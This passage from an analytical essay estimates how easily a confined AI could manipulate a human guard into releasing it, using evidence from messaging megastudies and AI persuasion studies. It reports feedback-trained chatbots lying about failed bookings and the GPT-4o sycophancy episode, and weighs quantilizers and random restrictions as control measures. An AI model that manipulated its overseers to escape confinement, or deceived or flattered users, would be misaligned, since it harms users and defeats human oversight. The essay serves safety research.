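people. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table applies the formula to Walmart's rates.

| Comparison | Difference | People per group | People in all |
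|---|---|---|---|
| A typical reminder and no message | 2.0 points | 8,300 | 190,000, for 22 reminders and a control group |
| The best reminder and a typical one | 0.9 points | 42,000 | 925,000, for 22 reminders |
| Two nearly equal reminders | 0.2 points | 850,000 | 19 million, for 22 reminders |

Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people, as it does when searching for the best of many biased coins. The totals are also a little too low, because comparing 22 reminders makes it more likely that a reminder will wrongly look best by chance.

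Milkman and colleagues had about 30,000 patients per group, enough to show that a typical reminder worked but too few to be sure which was best. If all 22 reminders had been equally good, luck alone would have put the top one about half a point above the average. The researchers therefore applied a correction that pulls extreme results towards the average, which lowered their estimate for the top reminder from 2.9 points to 2.7. Its real lead is probably smaller than it looked, though luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

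Another trial from the same flu season provides further evidence for this wording. *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through Text Messages* (2022) tested 19 reminders on 74,811 adults with upcoming doctor's appointments. The most effective one described the vaccine as "reserved for you" and raised vaccination by 3.1 percentage points (confidence interval 1.3 to 4.9). The average effect was 1.8 points, close to Walmart's, but only five of the 19 reminders clearly did better than no message, most likely because the groups averaged fewer than 4,000 people.

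Other winning messages have not done as well when retested. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, researchers looked for short messages that would persuade Americans to take precautions early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One message, based on reciprocity, did well in early tests. When they retested it about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, it did no better than a standard public health message. They couldn't tell whether the first result was luck or whether people had made up their minds in the meantime.

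### Reusing the winner

Once somebody has found a good phrase, other people can use it without repeating the search. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, sent COVID-19 booster reminders to patients of CVS, another American pharmacy chain. All eight versions described the booster as "waiting for you", a phrase from earlier trials. By reusing it, the researchers got much of the benefit of testing hundreds of thousands of people.

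Improving on the phrase was harder. In the CVS study of 3,662,548 patients, the eight reminders raised booster uptake within 30 days by 0.95 to 1.20 percentage points, from about 5%. The best one suggested a day, a time and a pharmacy for the appointment, and it beat the plain version by 0.2 points. Booster rates vary less by chance than flu shot rates because fewer people get boosters, so separating two reminders 0.2 points apart takes about 225,000 people per group instead of 850,000. Most of the CVS groups had more than 490,000. Even so, the best reminder at 30 days was not the best at 90 days, when one that cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was ahead by much less than the margin of error.

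Some behaviour barely responds to messages. In *Can reminder emails compel Americans to save*, Milkman, Benartzi and colleagues (2025) tested seven two-month email campaigns on nearly two million customers of an American bank. On average, the campaigns raised the share who made a one-time savings deposit by 0.05 percentage points. By the formula, a plain comparison would need about 5.5 million people per group to detect an effect that small reliably, though researchers need fewer if they know how much each customer saved before.

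### Writing the candidates

The 4.5-bit figure applies only if the list of 22 reminders already exists. *A guide to megastudies* describes how the Walmart researchers made their list. They invited roughly a hundred behavioural scientists to propose designs and received more than thirty. They merged similar ideas, dropped some that were impractical or looked unpromising, and kept nine. Twenty-eight teams of psychologists, economists and computer scientists turned these nine into the 22 reminders.

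Without the list, describing "A flu shot is waiting for you at Walmart" takes about 24 to 52 bits instead of 4.5, at Shannon's rates for forty characters of English with plenty of context. The list also reduced the number of trials needed, because every reminder on it had some effect. The scientists drew on decades of earlier research to write it, and neither the 4.5 bits nor the 690,000 patients include that evidence.

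### Can experts skip the testing?

If a forecaster could reliably tell researchers which half of a list contained the best message, that one bit of information would halve the number of people they needed to test. Milkman and colleagues asked experts and lay people to predict the Walmart results, and neither group expected "waiting for you" to win. In the CVS study, both groups expected the offer of a free return ride to the pharmacy to do best, but adding it to the ordinary reminder had no measurable effect.

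*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares experts' forecasts with very crude rules. In one experiment, researchers tried 53 ways of getting gym members to exercise more, and 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted the results. Assuming that none of the 53 would have any effect predicted the results at least as well as the practitioners did. The paper also covers the Walmart forecasts.

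Political professionals have a strong incentive to know which messages persuade people. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked both members of the public and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the effects of political messages. The study covered 172 messages on 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The professionals did no better than the public, and neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*.

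Relying on guesses can also produce a message that doesn't work. The Social Science Research Council (2025) describes a project that compared several ways of writing texts about COVID-19 boosters. The text based on the best guesses of experts and lay people was the only one that failed to raise booster rates. Texts based on surveys of people's preferences worked, and texts based on earlier experiments worked better.

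Experts do better in some other studies. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 treatments, some of which involved money. The average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and lay people predicted the effects of seven messages about face masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, though every group overestimated the effects. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the lay people.

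One likely reason for the difference is how much the treatments vary. Predicting that people will work harder for money is easier than ranking two polite reminders whose effects differ by a fifth of a point. If so, experts may help rule out hopeless candidates but be nearly useless for choosing among good ones. Language models can also make such forecasts, so computation might replace some trials.

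### What campaigns learn from testing their ads

Many political campaigns now pay to test their ads. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments covering 617 video ads and about half a million people. Fifty-one campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, ran the experiments through a company called Swayable in 2018 and 2020. Each person watched either an ad or an unrelated public service announcement, on a subject such as texting while driving, and then answered questions about the candidates. The archive included every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns couldn't leave out the ones that failed.

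The differences between ads were small. The table gives the ads' effects on how people said they would vote, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, which the researchers estimated by subtracting the variation that chance would produce.

| Elections | People per ad | Average effect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 479 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
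| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

A few hundred viewers can't reliably show which of two ads this similar is more persuasive. If 717 people watched each ad and answered a yes-or-no question about their vote, the difference between the ads would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Using a finer scale and adjusting for viewers' party and other traits reduces that error, but the true differences between ads in the presidential race were only a few tenths of a point.

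Testing can still be worthwhile, because a campaign doesn't have to be certain it has found its best ad. An ad that scores higher in a noisy test is more likely than not to be the better one, and a small improvement matters when millions of people will see it. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, the best strategy was to spend more than 10% of the media budget on testing. If the tests were perfect and the effects followed a bell curve, the best of five ads from the 2018 races would move voters by about 4.0 points on average instead of 2.3. For the presidential race, the figure would rise from 0.8 to about 1.15.

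The researchers also checked whether general theories could replace the tests. Assistants coded each ad for features such as its tone, its emotional appeal, who delivered the message, and how pushy it was. None of these features predicted an ad's effect well, and some that were associated with stronger effects in 2018 weren't in similar races in 2020. A campaign's records from one election may therefore be weak evidence about the next, even when the voters are largely the same people.

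These are effects on survey answers given right after watching an ad, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects on real votes. In 2018, people who had seen an ad were also less likely to answer "no opinion" than people who hadn't, which could bias the average effects. Comparisons between ads are more trustworthy, because "no opinion" was about equally common whichever ad people had watched.

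### From a crowd to one guard

The experiments needed so many people because the messages had small effects. If a text raised the flu vaccination rate from 30% to 80%, the same formula gives about 12 people per group as enough to detect the effect. A searcher might therefore need very few trials to recognise a powerful manipulation. The total number of people tested would depend mainly on how many candidates the searcher had to try before finding one, and so on how common powerful messages are.

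The campaign ads give a rough upper limit on that density, at least for messages that work on a whole crowd. If one ad in 200 could win over half of its viewers, a collection of 617 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A single such ad among the 137 from 2018 would have raised the spread to about 4 points, far above the 1.5 that Hewitt and colleagues found. Ads that powerful are probably rarer than one in 200, but we can't tell from the archive how much rarer. If the density were one in a thousand, testing a thousand candidates on a dozen people each would take 12,000 people, far fewer than Walmart's study used. If it were one in a million, testing a million candidates the same way would take 12 million people.

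A message meant for one guard only has to work on that guard. An average effect of two percentage points could mean that a reminder makes everyone slightly more likely to have a flu shot, or that it changes the minds of two people in a hundred and does nothing for the rest. In the second case, the number of people who could be persuaded depends on whether different reminders work on different people. If each of the 22 reminders changed the minds of a different 2% of patients, 44% of patients would have at least one reminder that worked on them. If all 22 worked on the same 2%, no reminder on the list would work on the other 98%. Each patient got only one of the reminders, so the averages are consistent with both possibilities.

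The first possibility is much more promising for a system in a box. If the system could send all 22 messages to a guard without making him suspicious, it would have a 44% chance of persuading him, even with no evidence about him. With 4.5 bits of ideal evidence, it could send a message that would persuade him on the first try, whenever the 22 included one.

The 2% figure is not an estimate of p0 for a real guard. Katherine Milkman told Quartz that the flu messages were meant for people who weren't highly motivated, and she didn't claim that they would overcome opposition to vaccines. A guard with orders to keep a door shut is more like a committed opponent of vaccines than like someone who keeps forgetting to go to the pharmacy.

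A guard who argues with a confined system tells it something new in every reply, whereas Walmart's researchers learned one fact about each patient, months later. The guard's replies could make the search far shorter than a test on many people. But the researchers could try 22 mediocre reminders because a patient who ignored one did not warn the next patient. A single guard may not allow a second attempt.

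## How do AI systems find messages that influence people, and at what cost?

A confined system that gets only one attempt to influence its guard may have made thousands of attempts on other people before anyone confined it. Companies train chatbots on users' ratings, and researchers have built programs that practise on simulated people. A system trained in these ways has largely finished searching for a message that works before it meets its guard, so a count of the messages it sends him omits that earlier search.

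### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win their users' approval. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The main chatbot, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every situation. In each round, it held 160 conversations for each kind of situation. The researchers then trained it to write more replies like those in the ten best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the ten worst-rated.

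Within a few rounds, the chatbot was telling users that failed bookings had gone through. One simulated user, a pharmacist who spent much of her salary on lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

*Bits of selection* measure how strongly a process filters its outputs. Choosing the best of n samples uses at most log2(n) bits, so keeping the best sixteenth of the conversations uses four bits per round. Four bits was probably enough because the ratings gave partial credit. Williams and colleagues suggest that their training method was good at picking up subtle changes that raised the rating, which would let it move toward outright encouragement in small steps.

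The method also relied on random variation to produce new replies, so it could reinforce only replies that the chatbot already wrote occasionally. The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening situations and used each at most once in training. A reply that the chatbot wrote once in a billion conversations would almost certainly never have come up, however effective it would have been.

This can happen even when few users are vulnerable. In one version, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging their bad habits. It learned to encourage those users while giving the others sensible advice. It could tell them apart because it had notes on each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

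Learning that a user belongs to the vulnerable 2% provides 5.6 bits of information. Averaged over all users, though, the notes provide at most 0.14 bits about who is vulnerable. Capping that average at 0.2 bits per user would not have stopped the chatbot from picking out its targets.

The chatbot learned to exploit vulnerable users even faster when the notes didn't mention gullibility and distinguished them from other users only by a preference for red over blue. In another version, both kinds of user began with the same words, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. If the two groups were the same size, each conversation must have given the chatbot, on average, at least 0.23 bits of information about which kind of user it was talking to.

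The weaknesses in these experiments were easy to find because the researchers had written them in. For example, the instructions for a vulnerable user said that the user would like the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend, and agreeing with people is an obvious thing to try. The results are therefore poor evidence of how easily real people give way, but better evidence that training will exploit even a rare weakness once it exists.

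Blocking one form of manipulation could also lead the chatbot to learn another. When Williams and colleagues had a separate model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

### Half a billion users

A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

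ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI post about the episode. OpenAI didn't say how many ratings went into the update. If one user in a thousand left a rating each week, that would be half a million trials a week, not far short of the total in the Walmart study. They would cost almost nothing, since these people were already using the chatbot.

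Before releasing the new model, OpenAI let a small number of users try it, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. Although the trial was meant partly to catch problems, it selected for approval in much the same way as the training had, so the process could favor flattery without anyone looking for it.

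This is a company's early diagnosis of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes, so the diagnosis doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, it supports the main finding of the simulated experiments, that a system can find ways to please people at the expense of their interests without anyone asking it to.

### Practising on a model of people

A system can avoid most trials on people if it has a good enough substitute for them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to steer people's choices. They considered training it directly on people unfeasible, because people respond slowly and the training needs a very large number of attempts.

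In the simplest task, a player repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the program, called the adversary, decided which squares would earn a reward. Its aim was to get the player to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't reward the target every time.

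The researchers trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network and tested it on 157 new people. These people chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary tended to reward the target when the player was likely to choose it. It used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square, and so was unlikely to see them.

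Each face gave the player at most one bit, so a game of 100 rounds carried at most 100 bits, and the adversary used no words. This is closer to manipulation than most persuasion experiments, because the adversary gave the players no reasons and exploited how they learn from rewards. But the players had little at stake in which square they chose. Dezfouli and colleagues also steered people in two other tasks, one about holding back a response and the other a game of social exchange. In the exchange game, they trained one adversary to increase its own gains and another to bring about a fair outcome.

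The data came from ordinary behaviour, since nobody had tried to manipulate the 484 original players. Once the network existed, the researchers could also have used it to train adversaries with other goals. However, the adversary got people to choose the target only 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the network. Dezfouli and colleagues think the people who supplied the data may have differed from those in the test. More generally, a search against a simulation may also exploit the simulation's mistakes, and those gains disappear with real people.

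Language models can now stand in for people in conversation, but imperfectly. Williams and colleagues found Llama-3-8B-Instruct too unrealistic to rate the chatbot's replies in one of their situations, so they used a different model there. They also found that language models were very bad at following instructions to give only occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, as real users do, so the researchers had to construct those ratings from scores.

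In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models instructed to change their minds. They used 56,283 of these conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to stand in for people by predicting how much a reply would change a person's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent only the one predicted to change the person's opinion most, so no person saw the other drafts.

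Choosing among 12 drafts uses at most 3.6 bits of selection, and choosing among 20, as in a later experiment, uses at most 4.3. Choosing among drafts increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100 with openly available models, but by only 0.6 points with commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which gives the predictor less variation to choose from.

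### What models can do without practice

The commercial models may also have gained little because they were already persuasive. In the same experiments, models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. The table shows the gains Hackenburg and colleagues made beyond this general ability.

| Addition | What it used | Gain in points |
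|---|---|---|
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | A comparison of eight instructions | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of several drafts, open models | 56,283 conversations | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of several drafts, commercial models | 56,283 conversations | 0.6 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | About 9,000 conversations | 0.3, possibly by chance |
| Information about the person | Opinions and reasons, sometimes also nine personal details | 0.4 |
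| A larger model | Ten times the computation in initial training | 1.6 |

These gains come from different comparisons, so they can't simply be added together. The researchers estimated that the best combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. Picking the best of eight instructions takes only three bits of information, and it raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Nearly four-fifths of that 10.6-point effect was therefore present before the choice.

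A year later, commercial models with this instruction were more persuasive than people who argue professionally or competitively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and human persuaders hold typed conversations about British policies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first two studies, the models shifted opinions by 13.9 points on average, compared with 4.7 for members of the public and 8.3 for elite debaters, who included four world champions.

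The researchers worked hard to improve the human side. They held a tournament in which 1,154 people competed in 9,475 conversations, and 87 of the top performers then faced the models. Choosing those 87 took at most 3.7 bits of selection, and the winners shifted opinions by 7.2 points. The debaters each spent about eight hours on paid research. Forty-three of them later had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI, saw how well their earlier conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could have been chance. The models reused the most effective instruction from the 2025 experiments, much as CVS reused "waiting for you".

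The models' advantage over the debaters depended on how much the models wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and started within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Cutting the length of replies by about 80% removed only about 30% of the effect. But the shorter replies still came to about 350 words per conversation, or between 1,000 and 3,000 bits at Shannon's rates for English, so the experiment doesn't show what a system could do with a limit of 5 bits.

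The longer conversations contained about 37 checkable claims, and the shorter ones about 12. The number of claims in a conversation correlated closely with its effect, for people as well as models. Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. One is that a person who hears more claims is more likely to hear one that appeals to them.

If that is right, each claim in a long reply is a separate attempt to persuade. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 2% chance of winning over a particular listener, independently of the rest. A reply with 12 claims would then have a 22% chance of winning the listener over, and a reply with 37 claims would have a 53% chance. A system could cover many possible weaknesses without knowing which one its listener has, and a limit on the number of messages would allow many more attempts than messages.

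Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. A persuader willing to use inaccurate claims therefore has more messages to choose from. But in the 2025 experiments, telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so most of the effect may come from the amount of information rather than from lies.

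The models also influenced what people did. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser. The models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people who answered again, and their effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But even a brief effect can be enough to manipulate a guard, who has to open the door only once.

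### What the systems knew about each person

Very little of this influence seems to have depended on facts about individuals. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. Others also received nine personal details, such as age, ideology and party. On average, this information added 0.4 points, about a twentieth of the usual effect, and no method of using it added as much as a full point.

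Even without a personal file, a model had some evidence about its target, because it could read what the person typed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message that participants read, and GPT-4.5, a larger model from OpenAI, was 52% more persuasive. Some of the difference may come from adapting to the person's replies. But a conversation also gives the model room for more arguments and holds the person's attention longer, so the comparison can't show how much the evidence contributed.

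Evidence about a target is also more useful when people respond differently to the same message. Arguments that persuade one person about a housing policy probably persuade many others. In the 2026 experiments, the models had a clear advantage over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, which suggests that one general approach worked on most people. In the simulated therapy sessions, by contrast, encouragement pleased the vulnerable users and displeased the others, so a single bit of information about the user could change which reply worked.

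A guard may be more like the therapy users. If only news of his brother would move him, a system won't discover that from his age and party, and a large supply of facts about housing won't help either. Personal information helps only a little in political conversations, which shows that a system can do without it when trying to change an average person's opinion modestly. Personal information may matter much more when the target is unusual and the system has to get him to disobey orders.

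Withholding information about a target can prevent some kinds of tailoring. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually harder to exploit than users because the model has no information about the individual who will judge its reply. It can learn only what works on raters in general. This protection weakens if the raters talk with the model, since their messages reveal information about them.

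### Most of the search was already done

The 200-word messages come closest to showing what a model can do in one attempt, with no replies to learn from. The published comparisons imply that they shifted readers' opinions by about 7 points. That figure doesn't show how many readers changed sides, so it isn't a success probability. The 2026 experiments do report how many people changed sides, but after whole conversations. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, though some of them might have changed their answer even without the conversation.

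Neither figure is an estimate of p0 for a guard. But for low-stakes persuasion, the chance that one message succeeds is clearly far higher than the one in 10^15 chance of guessing a 50-bit password, so the bound of 2^k × p0 gives little protection there.

Models can do this largely because they were trained on so much human writing. The smallest model in the 2025 experiments was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That text presumably includes the results of a huge number of earlier trials, since preachers, advertisers, campaigners and swindlers have long repeated the lines that worked and dropped many that didn't. The three bits that select the best of eight instructions include none of the information from that text.

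The models in all of the Hackenburg experiments were trained on large amounts of human text, as were the chatbots and simulated users in the feedback experiments. The experiments therefore show only that systems with similar background knowledge need little search to find messages that influence people. They can't show how long a system without such data would take to find one.

The adversary in the game with two squares was trained on no text, but it had indirect access to human behaviour through a practice partner trained on the choices of 484 people. If each person played 100 rounds, their left-or-right choices contained at most 48,400 bits of evidence, which was enough because the game was so simple. A designer who kept all human writing from a system but gave it records of what people did might still give it the evidence it needed to influence them.

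Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary without any records of human play, using 1,000 copies of a simple algorithm that learns from rewards. The adversary got the algorithm to choose the target square 73% of the time. Its main tactic was similar to the one that worked on people: it used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to choose the target. Some human weaknesses may be common to anything that learns from rewards, and a system might discover those without studying people. It would still need to learn that the guard has a brother and how to write the word.

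## Which limits on a confined system bound the search for a manipulation?

A low-bandwidth Oracle with 32 permitted answers can still give the most damaging of them every time, because capping the number of answers doesn't limit how carefully the system chooses among them. Overseers can limit that choice too, by leaving part of it to chance. Then even a system that knew exactly which words would get it released might have only a small chance of being able to send them.

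### Picking at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design of this kind called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top few per cent, rather than always taking the one with the highest score.

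Suppose a quantilizer sends the guard advice about maintaining the building. Its base distribution is the notes that human engineers would write, and one in a million of those notes would happen to get him to open the door. The quantilizer scores notes for usefulness and sends a random one from the top 1%. At worst, all the manipulative notes score well enough to be in that 1%. Their share of it is then a hundred times their share of all notes, so the chance of sending one is

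10^−6 / 0.01 = 10^−4,

or one in ten thousand. A system that always sent the highest-scoring note would manipulate the guard every time if a manipulative note came top.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general proof. Let q be the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. Outputs below the cut-off now have no chance of selection. Outputs above it keep their relative frequencies but share all of the probability instead of a fraction q of it, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. An output that straddles the cut-off gains no more than that. Adding up over all the bad outputs gives

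chance of a bad output ≤ (its chance under the base distribution) / q.

Keeping the top 1% uses log2(100), or about 6.6, bits of selection. With b bits of selection, the limit is 2^b times the base rate. This has the same form as 2^k × p0, the limit on what a system can do with k bits of evidence. But the limit on selection holds whatever the system knows, provided the draw is really random. Even if the system had read the guard's diary and ranked the notes by how likely they were to open the door, its chance of success would be at most one in ten thousand.

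Taylor proved a similar result for costs. MIRI reports that a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution. No other rule with the same guarantee gets a better average score. A rule that made some output more than ten times as likely would break the guarantee if all the cost came from that output.

The result for costs assumes that no output has a negative cost. Carey shows that the result can fail when outputs do hidden good as well as hidden harm. If a few of the engineers' notes do enormous harm and a few others do enormous good, their effects may cancel out on average in the base distribution. A quantilizer might then keep the harmful notes and drop the good ones, because its score measures neither effect. The result for probabilities doesn't need this assumption, since probabilities of manipulation are never negative and so can't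 cancel out.

Penalising unusual outputs does not adequately replace the random draw. Carey points out that a system that maximises its score minus a penalty for departing from human behaviour will still settle on a single output. If people would almost never have produced that output, there is practically no limit to how much more likely the system has made it.

Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, using scores that rewarded the wrong thing. In pinball, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better at what the designer wanted than systems that maximized the score. But only one quantilizer, in one of the control tasks, did much better than plain imitation of the human players. The quantilizers had to learn the base distribution from samples (380 recorded games for pinball), and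 Carey notes that the resulting errors can undermine the guarantee. No one could tell from a few hundred recordings whether people do something once in a million games.

### Choosing among drafts

In *best-of-n sampling*, a program writes n drafts at random and a selector picks one. Suppose overseers trust the program and use the confined system as the selector. The guard can receive a manipulative note only if at least one of the drafts is manipulative. If a fraction r of the program's notes are manipulative, the chance that n drafts include one is at most n × r. With a hundred drafts and an r of one in a million, the chance is again at most one in ten thousand, even if the system's goal is to get the door opened and it has the information needed to do so.

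This suggests another way to use a 5-bit output limit. Instead of reading all 32 permitted answers in advance, the designers of a low-bandwidth Oracle could have a trusted program draw 32 answers at random and let the system send only the number of the one it selects. If one in a million of the program's answers is manipulative, the chance of a manipulative answer is at most 32 in a million, even if nobody reads the list.

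A quantilizer that keeps the top 1/32 of the same distribution does about as well as picking the best of 32 random drafts, because those drafts include, on average, one from the top 1/32. Quantilizers may therefore resemble output limits, but the source of the drafts protects the guard in both cases. Random motor commands for a robot will almost always produce twitching, and getting a cup of coffee may take billions of draws. If people steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, the best of four attempts will probably be good enough, and choosing it takes two bits.

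Researchers often measure the effect of best-of-n with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made an output, averaged over the outputs the system sends. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this average is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. For a hundred drafts that is 5.2 bits, less than the 6.6 bits needed to pick one draft from a hundred. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) also covers selectors that favour high scores without always taking the top one, and it reports that the logarithm of n can be a very crude upper limit when there are a great many drafts.

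A cap on this average would protect the guard much less than a cap on the number of drafts. Suppose a message has a base rate of 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. A system that sent it 10% of the time and otherwise copied the base distribution would have an average shift of only 4.5 bits. Choosing the best of a hundred drafts produces a larger average shift, but raises that message's chance to at most about one in 10^13.

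### Where does the base rate come from?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. Selection makes good and bad outputs more likely by the same factor. If a fraction g of drafts would complete the task and a fraction r are manipulative, the system must generate about 1/g drafts to get, on average, one that completes the task. The chance that the set includes a manipulative draft is therefore at most about r/g.

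| Drafts that do the job | Drafts that manipulate | Drafts needed | Highest chance of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 million | no limit |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 million | 1 in a million |

Good drafts may be far more common than manipulative ones for routine work, but far rarer for the work that would justify building a very powerful system. For example, human engineers' notes probably contain flattery more often than a cure for cancer. Jermyn adds that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. With simple sampling, each further bit of selection doubles the number of drafts needed.

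Nobody knows r for a real guard, but it might be high, because a program that imitates human writing also imitates sales letters, begging letters and frauds. If one draft in a thousand is manipulative, choosing the best of a hundred could raise the chance of picking a manipulative one to nearly 10%. The actual chance may be close to that limit if the system chooses by the readers' approval, since flattery is likely to score well.

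Overseers could test a random sample of drafts on volunteers. If none of N drafts manipulates anyone, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3/N of all drafts are manipulative. If a million tests found no manipulation, that limit would be about three in a million, and the chance that the best of a hundred drafts is manipulative would be at most about three in ten thousand. But the tests would cover only volunteers, and they would miss any manipulation that nobody noticed.

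The drafts also have to vary. If a program predicted exactly what one engineer would write, it would produce the same note every time, and choosing among a hundred copies would achieve nothing. The LessWrong reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Random restrictions on an untrusted system

In 2024 Simon Fischer proposed a method for overseers whose only source of answers is a powerful system that might be hostile. They need an automatic way to check whether an answer does the job, as a computer can check a mathematical proof. They then add a condition unrelated to the job. A randomly chosen formula assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and the overseers accept only answers that pass the check and have the number 0.

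Suppose a trillion possible answers would pass the check, a thousand of those are dangerous, and m is a billion. Each dangerous answer has a one in a billion chance of meeting the random condition, so the chance that at least one of the thousand meets it is at most one in a million. About a thousand of the trillion acceptable answers should meet it. Fischer shows that the chance of none meeting it is less than m divided by the number of acceptable answers, which here is one in a thousand. Very probably, then, no dangerous answer meets the condition, so the system can't find one however well it searches.

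Picking one answer from a trillion takes about 40 bits, and the random condition uses up 30 of them, which leaves the system about 10 bits of choice. One acceptable answer in a billion is dangerous, and multiplying that rate by 2^10 gives about one in a million. Fischer's limit therefore also multiplies a base rate by 2^b, where b is the number of bits of choice left to the system.

The method depends on dangerous answers being rare. Fischer argues that they must be, because an answer that secretly serves another goal has to be finely tuned to it. Critics reply that a plan can be dangerous through a simple omission. For example, a plan to cure cancer might involve storing the results, and a copy of the AI system itself, in a database. Two reputable database programs would work, but one comes without a proper password and will soon leak everything. If half of all workable plans use the leaky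 program, a system that chooses between just two random plans has a 75% chance that at least one of them is leaky. Fischer answers that accidents of this kind are much easier to prevent than the schemes of a hostile superintelligence, for instance by keeping the computer off the internet.

That is a fair answer about leaks, but manipulative text may not be rare either. If a long report would pass the check just as well with "your brother forgave you" added at the end, then every acceptable report has a dangerous version, and no value of m will exclude the dangerous versions while keeping the acceptable ones. The method therefore suits formal proofs in a fixed format better than prose.

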